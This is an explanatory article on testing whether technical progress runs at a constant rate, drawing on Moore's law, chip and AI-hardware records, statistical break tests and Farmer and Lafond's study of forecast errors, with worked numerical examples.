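# Are rates of technical progress steady? Evidence from hardware and benchmark records

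## What is a steady rate of technical progress, and what data can test for one?

Technology forecasters estimate how fast a computer will run, how much a solar panel will cost or how well an AI model will do on a test in some later year. They often start by assuming a constant rate of progress. They calculate the percentage by which performance improved each year in the recent past and project the same percentage forward. This method owes much to Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at regular intervals. Analysts have since extended this method to disk drives, solar panels and AI systems.

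Whether last decade's improvement can be projected into the next depends on the technology. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) compares three long price histories. Over 150 years, the inflation-adjusted price of coal moved up and down by a factor of about three, with no lasting trend. The price of nuclear electricity in the United States rose by a factor of two or three. Solar modules fell from about $1,910 per watt in 1956 (in 2013 dollars) to $0.82 in 2013. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (Benson and Magee, 2018) cites improvement rates from 3.1% to 65% a year across technologies and describes each rate as roughly independent of time. A test of that claim has to examine how closely each technology keeps to its own rate.

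### Growth rate, doubling time and the logarithmic scale

The growth rate is the change in performance per year, as a percentage or as a logarithm. Guo, Park and Magee (2016), in *Decomposition and Analysis of Technological domains for better understanding of Technological Structure*, write a constant one as

q = q₀ · exp(k(t − t₀))

where q is performance in year t, q₀ is performance in a reference year t₀, and k is the logarithmic growth rate. Taking logarithms of both sides gives ln q = ln q₀ + k(t − t₀), the equation of a straight line with slope k. Hence the usual chart, with a logarithmic vertical axis on which equal distances stand for equal ratios: the step from 100 to 200 is as tall as the step from 1,000 to 2,000. Constant growth makes a straight line on such a chart, and a bend in the line means that the rate has changed.

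The doubling time is ln 2 divided by k, or about 0.69/k. Growth of 40% a year corresponds to k = 0.336 and a doubling time of about 2.1 years. Some analysts measure growth in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) instead. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research institute that tracks AI, reports that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, which is equivalent to doubling every nine months or growing by 0.40 orders of magnitude a year.

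Falling prices need more care, because a percentage fall is not equivalent to a rise of the same percentage. When a price drops 30% in a year, the same money buys 43% more. Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, a critique of the law's popular versions, converted yearly price falls of 20% and 30% into halving times of 45 and 32 months. Those are the doubling times for growth of 20% and 30% a year. Prices that fall 20% or 30% a year halve in about 37 or 23 months.

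An average can also hide a change in the rate. Farmer and Lafond estimate that the price of solar modules, a prominent example of long-run progress, has fallen by about 10% a year since 1980. Their prices for 1956 and 2013 imply an average fall nearer 13% a year over the whole period, which implies a fall of roughly 16% a year before 1980.

No real record lies exactly on a line, so a definition of "constant" also has to cover the deviations. Many analysts fit a trend line and assume that performance returns to it after each deviation. Farmer and Lafond prefer a random walk with drift, in which performance changes each year by a constant average amount (the drift) plus a random shock whose effect is permanent. Both models have a constant underlying rate, but under the random walk a bad year lowers every later value, and forecast errors should grow the further ahead one forecasts.

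### Moore's statement and his revision

Moore's law began as an observation about the cost of chip components. Gordon Moore, who ran research and development at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, described it in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965). A chip with few components wastes its package, and a chip with too many is often defective, so each year some number of components gives the lowest cost per component. That number was about 50 in 1965. Moore wrote that it had grown by "roughly a factor of two per year", saw no reason why the rate should not stay nearly constant for at least ten years, and projected 65,000 components by 1975. He called the longer term "a bit more uncertain".

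Moore's article contains two sets of evidence that, as Tuomi points out, do not quite agree. Moore's cost curves put the lowest cost per component at about 10 components per chip in 1962 and 50 in 1965, growth of about 71% a year. Ten more years at that pace would give roughly 11,000 components. The figure of 65,000 comes from counting the components on actual chips since 1959 and assuming that the count doubles every year. Sixteen doublings of a single component make 65,536.

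Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, divided the growth since 1959 into three sources. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, attributed a factor of about 20 to larger chips and a factor of about 32 to finer lines, which together explain a 640-fold increase. Annual doubling required an increase of about 65,000-fold, so he credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning layouts that wasted less of the surface. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors become sums, the three contributions average 0.19, 0.22 and 0.29 a year over the sixteen years, which add up to the 0.69 of an annual doubling. Moore thought that cleverness could add at most another factor of four. Without it, the other two sources yield 0.40 a year, a doubling every 1.7 years. He suggested that the new slope "might approximate a doubling every two years"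 by the end of the decade.

Moore asked which causes of growth could continue, and so predicted the slowdown before it appeared in the data. A statistical test relies on the data, so it can detect a change only after it has happened.

Tuomi raises two objections to the 1975 account. First, Moore changed his measure without saying so, from the chip with the cheapest components to the most complex chip on the market. Second, the newest point on his chart was a memory chip with 16,384 bits, which Moore plotted at around 32,000 components and treated in his calculation as if it had about 64,000. The second objection weakens the forecast of 65,000 more than the rate, because even a true count of 16,384 would mean fourteen doublings in sixteen years, or one every 14 months instead of every 12. The change of measure is more serious. The Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short online history of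 the law, adds that the newer data behind the revision included more microprocessors, which pack components less densely than memory chips do. Such a shift in the mix of products can lower a growth rate even if the underlying technology has not slowed.

The popular version, with a doubling every 18 months, is not Moore's. Tuomi quotes him as saying that a colleague at Intel derived it by combining the two-year rule with rising clock speeds. Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, instead traces it to memory chips, whose capacity quadrupled about every three years. The doubling time makes a large difference over a decade. Doubling every year multiplies the count by 1,024, every 18 months by about 100, and every two years by 32.

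### Four departures from a constant rate

A trend break is a date at which the growth rate changes. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) model the logarithm of performance as two straight lines that meet at a date τ, with slope β before it and β + γ after it.

A level shift is a one-off jump after which the old growth rate resumes. In a clear case from Tuomi, Intel introduced a 300 MHz Celeron processor with 7.5 million transistors in June 1998. Its successor a couple of months later had 19 million, because Intel had moved fast memory from separate chips onto the processor itself, a move that can happen only once. AI chips may be a similar case. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, finds that speed in 16-bit arithmetic grew 36% a year and notes that new number formats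 and specialised circuits brought further gains. A chart that switches to a new format halfway would mix those gains into the trend.

Gradual curvature means that the growth rate changes a little every year instead of at a single date, so doubling times gradually shrink or lengthen. Curvature and a trend break are hard to tell apart in practice. Nagy and colleagues rejected a constant rate for all six of the long computing and communication records they studied, but could not determine whether a line with a break or a smooth curve fitted better.

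Saturation means that performance approaches a ceiling, so growth is fast at first and then fades, following an S-curve. Benchmark scores with a maximum of 100% behave like this by construction, so a flattening score may mean only that the test has become too easy. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many AI tests into a single scale because individual benchmarks saturate quickly. Benson and Magee also distinguish performance from adoption, the share of people who use a technology. Adoption nearly always follows an S-curve, and it can level off while performance continues to rise at its old rate.

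Suppose an index stands at 100 and grows 40% a year. In *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, Rahman (2024) reports this growth rate for the energy efficiency of the leading AI chips.

| Course of the index | After 10 years | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 40% | 2,890 | 15,600 |
| Trend break: 20% from the sixth year on | 1,340 | 3,330 |
| Level shift: doubles once within the first ten years, otherwise 40% | 5,790 | 31,100 |
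| Curvature: 40% in the first year, then two points more each year | 5,350 | 63,500 |
| Saturation: starts near 40%, ceiling at 1,000 | 820 | 970 |

The trend break and constant growth are identical for the first five years. By year ten, a forecast that assumes constant growth is too high by a factor of 2.2, and the series doesn't reach the level forecast for that year until a little after year fourteen. The level shift and the upward curve end the decade within 8% of each other, but five years later one is twice the other. The forecast depends on the growth rate at the end of the record, where the data are thinnest.

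### What a test needs

The performance measure has to mean the same thing from the first year to the last. *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), from the statistics site Our World in Data, measures theoretical peak speed per inflation-adjusted dollar, always at 32-bit numerical precision. GPUs are graphics chips that perform many calculations at once, and most AI systems run on them. Benchmark suites, which are fixed sets of tasks that different machines run in the same way, are harder to keep constant because their publishers revise them every few years, and the old and new scores are not directly comparable. When several features of a product matter, the analyst has to combine them, using either a price index or data envelopment analysis, a method that compares each product with the best combinations of features on offer.

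Each product needs a date, and there are several reasonable ways to choose one. A 16-kilobit memory chip was available in 1976, but Tuomi says it perhaps belongs in 1983 if dated by shipment volumes. At a doubling every two years, capacity would grow elevenfold over those seven years. The industry's own roadmap gave separate dates for demonstration, introduction and volume production. For one later memory chip, these were 1997, 1999 and (as then expected) 2003. Any of these conventions will do if the analyst applies it throughout, but switching partway through the record produces a false break in the trend.

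The analyst also needs a rule for which products count. Nagy and colleagues kept only products that beat everything before them. This traces the frontier, the best performance available at each date. Gaps in the data on ordinary products don't affect it, but it leaves fewer data points. Tuomi plotted every Intel processor up to the Pentium III, including the cheap and mobile versions (the Pentium II alone came in 18 variants), so his chart reflects Intel's marketing as well as its engineering. For the performance per dollar of AI chips, Epoch AI averages over what customers bought in each quarter. Its average is below the best chip on sale because most of the money goes to Nvidia, whose margins are relatively high.

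Measuring value for money requires prices, and measuring energy efficiency requires power figures. In Epoch AI's comparison of two Nvidia chips, the recent GB300 delivers roughly 200 times the performance of the 2016 P100 but costs about 5.5 times as much, so performance per dollar rose only about 37-fold. Epoch AI takes chip specifications from manufacturers' datasheets and looks for launch prices in news coverage and price archives, but many fields remain empty. Economists who study whole computers use a quality-adjusted price, an index that treats a better product at the same price as a fall in price. Unadjusted prices miss these improvements. By Tuomi's account, the unadjusted price of the median desktop computer in the United States roughly doubled between 1976 and 1990 and by 1999 was back near its 1978 level.

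Finally, the record has to be long enough on both sides of the suspected change. The series that Farmer and Lafond collected often had only 15 or 20 points. Splitting one in the middle leaves eight or ten on each side, so few that one unusual year can noticeably change the estimated slope. Farmer and Lafond respond by pooling many technologies. Pooling shows how large forecast errors usually are, but not whether a particular technology's rate of progress has changed.

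### What a test returns

With these inputs a test can return several kinds of answer, and published work has examples of each.

| Output | Example |
|---|---|
| Growth rate | 36% a year for the 16-bit speed of AI chips (Rahman) |
| Interval around the rate | 36% to 66% a year, with 49% as the central estimate, for the performance per dollar of AI chips bought (Epoch AI) |
| Break date, if any | Around World War II for computer speed (the economist William Nordhaus, quoted by Nagy and colleagues) |
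| Forecast value with a probability | About a 5% chance that solar modules cost as much in 2030 as in 2013, or more (Farmer and Lafond) |
| Arrival date | The time at which sending music over the internet matches posting CDs, in albums delivered per dollar (Benson and Magee) |

The interval deserves as much attention as the rate, because differences in annual growth compound. Over ten years, growth of 36% a year multiplies performance by 22, while growth of 66% a year multiplies it by almost 160. Such an interval comes from fitting a single exponential trend, so it does not account for the possibility that the rate will change.

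The date when a new technology catches up with an old one is also sensitive to how fast the new one improves. Suppose the new technology starts with a tenth of the old one's performance and improves 40% a year, while the old one improves 5% a year. The new technology catches up in ln 10 / (ln 1.40 − ln 1.05), which is 8 years. If it improves 30% a year instead, it takes nearly 11 years.

### One family of chips, several answers

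Whether Intel's processors improved at a steady rate depends on the measure. Tuomi found that growth in transistor counts slowed, with a doubling time of about 22 months in the first decade after 1971, closer to 33 months after the introduction of the 80386 family, and about 54 months in the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families. He found no such slowdown over much of the same period in the manufacturer's ratings in millions of instructions per second, which doubled in a little over three years in the first decade and in about the same time in the next, though the later fit was poor.

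The disagreement continued in later years. Flamm found that the speed of Intel desktop processors on standard tests of integer tasks (such as compiling code or compressing video) rose by about 58% a year from 1995 to 2000, by about 33% from late 2000 to 2004, and by 17% from 2005 to 2016. Clock rates stopped rising around 2003–4, when the chips became too hot. Yet by Intel's own figures, the company more or less kept its pace in reducing manufacturing costs, with the cost of a transistor falling by 14 to 22% a year from 2002 to 2014.

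A steadier series can be weaker evidence of a steady rate. In Intel's figures, the silicon area per transistor shrinks by exactly the same proportion in five successive generations, which Flamm finds puzzling. He suspects that Intel drew a long-run trend instead of averaging real factory data. If he is right, the figures cannot test whether the rate was constant, because Intel assumed a constant rate when it produced them.

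The same problem arises with AI models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that much of the recent improvement in benchmark scores required models that cost more to run, so rising scores overstate the progress per dollar. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year at the frontier. Forecasting what the best system will be able to do requires data on scores, while forecasting what an ordinary firm will be able to afford requires data on prices. There is no reason to expect scores and prices to improve at the same rate, or their rates to change in the same year.

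## How can a statistical test tell a change of rate from noise?

Measured growth varies from year to year even when the underlying rate is constant, because products launch early or late and every measurement contains some error. A chart of yearly growth rates always has better and worse stretches, which readers can easily mistake for a change in the underlying rate. A statistical test estimates how often ordinary year-to-year variation alone would produce a change as large as the one observed.

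Most of these tests come from economics, where researchers apply them to output, prices and interest rates. They work the same way on hardware records, which tend to be much shorter.

### A break at a known date

The economist Gregory Chow published the basic test in 1960. It suits an analyst who suspects a particular date for reasons outside the data, such as the introduction of a new manufacturing process. The analyst fits one model to the whole record, then separate models to the years before and after that date. Two models always fit at least as well as one, so the question is whether they fit better by more than chance would explain. Zivot (2003), in *Lectures on Structural Change*, gives the test statistic as

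F = [(S − S₁ − S₂) / k] / [(S₁ + S₂) / (n − 2k)]

Here S is the sum of squared residuals (gaps between data and model) for the single model, and S₁ and S₂ are the sums for the two separate models. The number of observations is n, and k is the number of parameters in each model. In a test of average growth, the only parameter is the mean, so k = 1.

Take ten invented yearly growth rates, in logarithms. The first five are 0.30, 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 and 0.45, and the next five are 0.20, 0.10, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.05. Average growth falls from 0.35 to 0.15, which means that the doubling time lengthens from 2.0 to 4.6 years. The calculation runs as follows:

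- Around their own mean of 0.35, the first five years have squared deviations that sum to S₁ = 0.025. The last five, around 0.15, give S₂ = 0.025 as well.
- Around the overall mean of 0.25, all ten years give S = 0.15.
- The numerator of F is 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10. The denominator is 0.05/8 = 0.00625.
- F = 0.10/0.00625 = 16.

The analyst compares F with a critical value, the level F would exceed in only 5% of records if the rate were constant. For ten observations and one parameter, the critical value is 5.32, assuming independent and normally distributed errors. An F of 16 or more would occur by chance in about one record in 250, so the analyst rejects a constant rate.

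If the scatter stays the same but the two means are 0.30 and 0.20, S₁ and S₂ do not change, S falls to 0.075, and F = 0.025/0.00625 = 4. Chance alone would produce an F that large in about 8% of records, so an analyst using the usual 5% standard would miss the break, even though growth has fallen by a third.

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a change that really happened. If the true rates were 0.30 and 0.20 with this much scatter, a test on ten years of data would detect the change only about 40% of the time, even if the analyst knew the date of the change. With true rates of 0.35 and 0.15, the power is above 90%. F grows with the square of the change in the rate but only in proportion to the length of the record, so a change half as large needs a record four times as long. With rates of 0.30 and 0.20, the analyst would need forty years of data to get back to an F of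 16.

A test is also more likely to detect a change if it splits the data at the right date. Zivot simulated 200 observations in which the average jumped halfway through. The F statistic was 377 when he split the data at the true date, but only 13 when he split it a quarter of the way through and 11 at three quarters.

### A break at an unknown date

In most technology records, nobody knows beforehand when the rate might have changed. Also in 1960, Richard Quandt proposed calculating F for every possible date and taking the largest value. Dates very close to either end leave too little data on one side, so analysts usually exclude dates in the first and last 15% of the record. This leaves seven candidate dates in the ten-year example.

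| Split after year | F with means 0.35 and 0.15 | F with means 0.30 and 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 16.0 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 4.3 |
| 7 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0.7 |

The largest F needs a higher critical value because every additional date tested is another chance for a run of good years to fall on one side of a split. Ordinary F tables don't apply, since under a constant rate there is no break date to estimate. In a long record, the 5% critical value for one known date and one parameter is 3.84. For a search over the middle 70% of the record, Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, obtained 8.68 from 100,000 simulations. Anatolyev and Kosenok (2009), in *Another numerical method of finding critical values for the Andrews stability test*, calculated the value directly and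 got 8.86. They attribute the small difference partly to the simulations' use of discrete steps to approximate continuous time. Widening the search to the middle 90% raises the critical value to 9.90.

These critical values all assume a large sample. With ten observations, the critical value for a known date rises from 3.84 to 5.32, so the critical value for a search is presumably well above 8.86. A rough check can be made without it. If there is no break, an F of 16 or more has a probability of about 0.4% at any one date, so the probability of finding one among seven dates is at most about 2.8%. The break from 0.35 to 0.15 is therefore significant at the 5% level even if the analyst had no date in mind. For a more accurate probability, the analyst can simulate thousands of ten-year records without a break and count how often the largest F in a record is at least 16.

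The test can also get the date of a change wrong. In the right-hand column of the table, the largest F is 4.3, after year six, but the change built into the numbers comes after year five. When a break is small, one odd year can move its estimated date. *Pre and Post Break Parameter Inference* (Elliott and Müller, 2008) shows that, unless the break is large, treating the estimated date as the true one makes the confidence intervals for the rates before and after it too narrow.

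A gradual change can also produce a large F. In another of Zivot's simulations, one coefficient of the model drifted a little at every step. The search produced an F of 113 and dated the break to observation 77, where nothing special had happened. An analyst who wants to claim a trend break therefore has to compare a model with a break directly against one with gradual curvature.

### Several breaks

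If growth speeds up and later returns to its old pace, a test for a single break can miss both changes, because any one split leaves fast and slow years mixed on at least one side. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed the standard procedure for detecting several breaks at unknown dates.

The analyst first sets a maximum number of breaks and a minimum distance between them. A computer then finds the best-fitting dates for each number of breaks, from one up to the maximum, and calculates a statistic that tests each fit against a constant rate. The largest of these is the UDmax statistic. If it is below its critical value, the analyst stops and reports no significant break.

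If the test statistic is above the critical value, the analyst next tests one break against two by splitting the record at the best single break date and searching each part for another break. With 15% trimming, the 5% critical value at this stage is about 10.1, higher than for the first break because chance could now produce a break in either part. If the second break is significant, the analyst tests two against three, and continues until an additional break is not significant. Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel (2006), in *Shifting Trends in Semiconductor Prices and the Pace of Technological Progress*, used this procedure on chip prices and allowed at most two breaks, partly because their series were too short for a test for a third break to have much power.

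Segmented regression is a related method that starts from the fitted lines. The analyst draws several straight lines through the logarithm of performance and picks the dates that minimise the sum of squared residuals. The lines can be made to meet, which allows only a bend, or left free to jump as well. Every extra segment improves the fit, so the analyst needs a rule for when to stop. A common one is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

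BIC = n · ln(SSR/n) + p · ln n

SSR is the sum of squared residuals, p is the number of estimated parameters, and the preferred model is the one with the lowest BIC. The same formula applies to segments of constant average growth, as in the ten-year example. One break there adds two parameters, a second mean and a date, which raises the penalty by 2 × ln 10 = 4.6. Cutting the SSR from 0.15 to 0.05 lowers the first term by 10 × ln 3 = 11.0, so the BIC is lower with the break. The best second break would only separate a single unusual year, and it would lower the first term by another 2.9, less than the 4.6 it would add to the penalty.

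With means of 0.30 and 0.20, the best single break lowers the first term of BIC by 4.3 but raises the penalty by 4.6, so BIC is slightly lower for a constant rate. If an analyst counts the extra mean as a parameter but not the date of the break, the penalty rises by only 2.3 and the test selects a break. In short records, such details can decide the result.

The choice of method matters in longer records too. The documentation for EViews, a statistics package, compares several of these rules on 103 quarterly observations of the US real interest rate. Adding one break at a time gives three breaks, BIC gives two and UDmax gives one. Taking the largest number of breaks that is significant against no break gives five. A claim that a technology's growth rate changed twice is hard to judge unless the analyst names the rule used to count the changes.

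### Why analysts test yearly changes

The ten numbers in the example are yearly changes in the logarithm of performance. Most charts instead fit lines to performance itself. Whether that is reliable depends on how long shocks last.

Suppose each year's deviation of log performance from its trend equals ρ times the previous year's deviation plus a new shock. If ρ is 0.7, a deviation fades by 30% a year, and about half of it is gone after two years. If ρ is 1, a deviation never fades, and the series has what statisticians call a unit root. The simplest such series is the random walk with drift, which Farmer and Lafond prefer.

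A series with a unit root wanders away from any straight line even though its underlying rate is constant. In the ten-year example, the scatter of yearly growth around its mean is about 0.08. If those shocks are permanent, they add up over ten years to a typical deviation of 0.08 × √10, or about 0.25, which puts performance 28% above or 22% below the line. The deviations also come in long runs, since a series above the line this year will probably be above it next year. A line with a bend can fit such a run closely, which looks like evidence of a break. *Spurious Break* (Nunes, Kuan and Newbold, 1995) showed that when a series has a unit root and no break, the usual method of estimating a break date can give a date near the middle of the series.

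Taking yearly changes, known as differencing, limits the effect of each permanent shock to the year in which it happened. If the series is a random walk with drift, its yearly changes vary independently around a constant mean, as Chow's and Quandt's tests require.

Differencing also makes trend breaks easier to tell from level shifts. In yearly changes, a trend break appears as a lasting step from one average to another, while a level shift appears as a single unusual year. A one-off doubling, for example, adds 0.69 to that year's log growth and nothing to later years. According to *Testing for Breaks in Trends with an Application to Fertility* (Doornik, 2022), differencing also avoids an error that can occur when a record has two trend breaks and the analyst looks for only one. A search in levels can then settle on a wrong date, and a longer record may not correct the error.

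If shocks do fade, differencing adds noise that makes a real break harder to find. For example, if a faulty measurement overstates one year's performance by 0.10, the yearly change will be 0.10 too high in that year and 0.10 too low in the next.

Analysts often use a Dickey-Fuller test to help them choose. They regress each year's change on the previous year's level, usually with a time trend:

Δyₜ = a + b·t + γ·yₜ₋₁ + eₜ

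γ is negative if performance returns to a trend line, since an unusually high level should then be followed by below-average growth, and zero if shocks are permanent, since the level then has no effect on later growth. The test assumes a unit root (γ = 0) and rejects it when the t-statistic of γ is sufficiently negative. In large samples with a time trend, the 5% threshold is about −3.4, compared with −1.6 in an ordinary one-sided test.

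This test has little power in a short record. With fifteen points it is very hard to tell a ρ of 0.8 from a ρ of 1, so failing to reject a unit root is weak evidence that there is one. In *Spurious rejections by Perron tests*, Kim, Leybourne and Newbold (1999) note that a break in a series with permanent shocks can lead a Dickey-Fuller test to wrongly reject the unit root. The analyst would then fit lines to levels, which is unsafe for such a series. A break can also cause the opposite error, because a series that stays close to a trend line with one bend can look like a random walk.

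Tests for breaks and tests for a unit root therefore each require the other's result. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, ranks methods for separating unit roots from broken trends among the three major advances of the preceding fifteen years. Doornik suggests running the break test on both levels and changes and using the larger statistic, with critical values that allow for this choice. In his simulations, this limits false alarms fairly well even when shocks are permanent. For a short hardware record, yearly changes are the safer default unless there is strong reason to think that shocks fade.

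### False alarms and missed breaks

Many analysts see a bend in the chart at 2012 and then run Chow's test for that year. Because they chose the date from the data they are testing, 3.84 is the wrong critical value, although they calculated only one F. In Andrews' table, even a search limited to dates between 47% and 53% of the way through a record has a 10% critical value of 3.93. An analyst who picks the date with the highest F in that window and compares that F with 3.84 will therefore find a false break slightly more than 10% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Trying several starting years or performance measures and reporting the most striking result has a similar effect, and no standard table corrects for it.

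Forecasters are usually most interested in the most recent years, which are the hardest to test. Suppose growth in the example falls from 0.35 to 0.15 with the same scatter, but only the final year is at the new rate. F is then 5.8 instead of 16, which is just above the critical value for a known date but far below the one for a search. A search with normal trimming would exclude the last year anyway.

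In *End-of-Sample Instability Tests*, Andrews (2003) developed a test for changes followed by very few observations, possibly just one. It compares how badly a constant-rate model fits the last stretch with how badly it fits earlier stretches of the same length. Unlike Chow's test for the same problem, it doesn't assume normally distributed errors, but it needs a long history. A ten-year record contains only seven earlier, overlapping two-year stretches, so even with no break the last two years would fit worst about one time in eight.

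van Norden (2010), in *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth*, shows what happens when an analyst repeats such a test as new data arrive. He applied it to Canadian output per worker as the statistics stood in each quarter from 1990 to 2009. Signs of a break came up several times, mostly in recessions, and then tended to vanish. Those in the 2001 data were gone by early 2002. Fairly strong evidence of a change in early 1999 lasted until May 2002, when the statistical agency revised its output figures, and then disappeared completely. Revisions could also work the other way and reveal breaks in the 1990s that the original figures had not shown.

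Productivity grew by 1.4% a year on average. In his simulations, a lasting change of half that rate, 0.7 percentage points, was detected within five years only about half the time. Technology records have higher growth rates and possibly larger changes, but far fewer observations than eighty or more quarters of national statistics.

Correlated errors make a record look more informative than it is. If above-average years tend to follow one another, five good years in a row are weaker evidence of a higher rate than they would be if the years were independent. In a long series where half of each year's error carries over to the next, the variance of an average is three times what it would be with independent errors. An F statistic that assumes independence is therefore about three times too large, so an F of 16 falls to about 5.3 after correction.

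Analysts sometimes create this correlation themselves. If a benchmark has results only every second year and someone fills the gap by splitting a two-year gain of 0.50 into two yearly gains of 0.25, the extra observation adds no information. Moving averages have the same effect on a larger scale. Analysts usually correct for the correlation by including the previous year's growth in the model or by using standard errors that allow for it. But Doornik warns that an overlooked break can look like correlation, in which case the correction may hide the change the analyst is looking for.

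Data that include only record-setting products, like those Nagy and colleagues used, can show faster progress for a while when more companies enter a market, even if the typical product improves at its old rate. This happens because the best of a large group is usually better than the best of a small one. If the performance of new products follows a bell curve, the best of 10 is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 is about 2.5 above it. Buyers benefit from the faster progress, but it will slow once the number of products stops growing.

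A lucky measurement also stays in such a record until something beats it, which makes the years after it look stagnant. A list of record-setters ends with the latest record, so if that dates from 2022 and no product has beaten it by 2025, the list omits three years without progress. The analyst can add them by noting the best available performance every year, whether or not it changed.

### When the test does not reject a constant rate

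When a test fails to reject a constant rate, the data are compatible with one, but they may be equally compatible with a large change. In the example with means of 0.30 and 0.20, the estimated change is −0.10, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.22 to +0.02. That interval includes both no change in growth and a fall of more than two thirds.

The width of that interval is more useful than whether the test finds a significant break. With forty years of data, the same scatter and no difference between the two halves, the interval would run from about −0.05 to +0.05. The analyst still could not claim that the rate was exactly constant, but could rule out a change of 0.10 halfway through. Ten years of data cannot rule out a change that large, so a forecaster who reads "no significant break" as "no break" risks a large error. If growth had fallen from 0.30 to 0.20 halfway through, the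 forecaster would project the ten-year average of 0.25, and a decade later the forecast would be 65% too high.

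## How far ahead can a constant rate be projected?

Forecasters who can't tell whether a technology's rate of progress has changed usually project its average past rate. To measure how far off such projections tend to be, Farmer and Lafond derived the expected size of the errors from the random walk with drift model, then compared it with the errors of several thousand forecasts based on old price records.

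In symbols, their model of a technology's cost is

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here yₜ is the logarithm of the cost of one unit in year t, μ is the drift (negative when costs fall), and nₜ is that year's shock. The standard deviation of the shocks, K, is the technology's volatility. To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster adds τ times the average past yearly change in y to its latest value.

A forecast from a fitted trend line starts on the line, which may be some way from the current price. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) projected the cost of solar electricity this way from data ending in 2009. Solar costs had risen in the preceding years, so the forecast for the next year was sharply below the last observed cost. A random-walk forecast would have started from that observed cost. In Farmer and Lafond's data, random-walk forecasts were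 more accurate on average, especially for the first few years ahead.

### Thousands of forecasts from old prices

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies, mostly from a database that the Santa Fe Institute had assembled from published sources. They kept the 53 whose costs showed a statistically significant fall in a one-sided test at the 10% level. Of these, 39 are chemicals or metals and only four are hardware: transistors, memory chips, hard disks and laser diodes. The 13 they dropped include crude oil, petrol, corn and nuclear electricity.

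No forecaster could have applied this filter at the time, because it uses the whole record, including the years being forecast. It would probably have excluded a technology that became cheaper for a decade and then more expensive again, which is exactly the kind of case where a constant-rate projection does badly. The filter also removes some technologies that were improving, but too slowly or erratically to show it in a short record. The measured errors therefore describe technologies that kept improving, and they are probably too small for a young technology when nobody knows whether it will do the same.

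For each technology, Farmer and Lafond took a window of six consecutive years of costs and estimated μ and K from the five yearly changes. They forecast every later year in the record, up to 20 years ahead, then moved the window forward a year and repeated the process. Such short windows waste data, but they leave many later years for testing the forecasts. In all, the procedure produced 6,391 forecasts.

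The average of five yearly changes in log cost depends only on the first and last costs, because the costs in between cancel out. A short window is therefore sensitive to errors at its end points. If the last log cost is 0.10 too high, the average yearly change will be 0.02 too high. A ten-year forecast will then be 0.30 too high, with 0.10 coming from the starting point and 0.20 from the drift.

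Farmer and Lafond divided each forecast error by the volatility they estimated from the same window so that they could pool technologies as different as memory chips and beer. Long records still count for more, and a 79-year series for American milk supplies 1,270 of the forecasts, about a fifth of the total. However, giving every technology equal weight did not change the results in any important way.

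### How the errors grow

If the shocks are independent of one another, the variance of the forecast error is

K²(τ + τ²/m)

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes behind the estimate of the drift.

The first term, K²τ, comes from future shocks, which add K² to the variance each year. The second term, K²τ²/m, comes from error in the estimated drift. The estimate is an average of m changes, so it has variance K²/m, and a forecast τ years ahead multiplies its error by τ and its variance by τ². The two terms are equal when τ equals m. At longer horizons, error in the estimated drift adds more variance than future shocks do.

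Because the forecaster also has to estimate K, squared errors divided by the estimated variance are larger on average by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), where m is the number of past changes. This factor is 2 with five past changes but only 1.12 with twenty.

Transistor prices had a drift of −0.50, a fall of 39% a year, and a volatility of 0.24. With twenty past changes and a forecast ten years ahead:

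- The central forecast is a change of 10 × −0.50 = −5.0, and e⁵ is 148, so the price falls by a factor of 148.
- The variance is 0.24² × (10 + 100/20) = 0.0576 × 15 = 0.864, which gives a standard deviation of 0.93.
- The 95% band is 1.96 × 0.93 = 1.82 either way, or a factor of 6.2.

The price should fall by a factor of between 24 and 920. That range is wide, but each end is only 1.82 natural-log units from the central forecast, which is less than four years of average progress. A buyer who budgets for the central forecast would therefore usually get that price within about four years of the planned date.

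Solar module prices fell more slowly relative to their volatility, with a drift of −0.10 and a volatility, K, of 0.15. A solar price forecast based on eight or fewer past changes would have a 95% band that included "no change" at every horizon, because uncertainty about the drift would grow as fast as the predicted change.

### Predicted and actual errors

The squared errors in the actual forecasts were about twice as large as this formula predicts. Farmer and Lafond therefore let part of each year's shock carry over into the next:

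yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = μ + vₜ + θvₜ₋₁

The v's are independent shocks and θ is the share that carries over. If θ is positive, good years tend to follow good years and the errors build up faster. With a long record and a distant horizon, the correction multiplies the variance by about (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²).

Most of the records are too short to estimate θ reliably on their own, so Farmer and Lafond used one value for all technologies. They first averaged the separate estimates and got 0.25, which raises the variance by a factor of about 1.5, too little to explain the errors they found. If 0.25 were right, a distribution of errors at least this far from the predicted one would arise by chance at most about 1% of the time. The value that best matched the size of the errors was 0.63, which raises the variance by a factor of 1.9. With that value, predicted and actual errors agreed closely at nearly every horizon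 up to 20 years.

This agreement is weaker evidence for constant rates than it looks. A θ chosen to match the errors reflects anything that made them large, including changes in the drift. Farmer and Lafond say their data contain several clear trend breaks, which they did not model but which affected the errors. The wider band is a good guide to how large the errors in such forecasts have been, whatever caused them.

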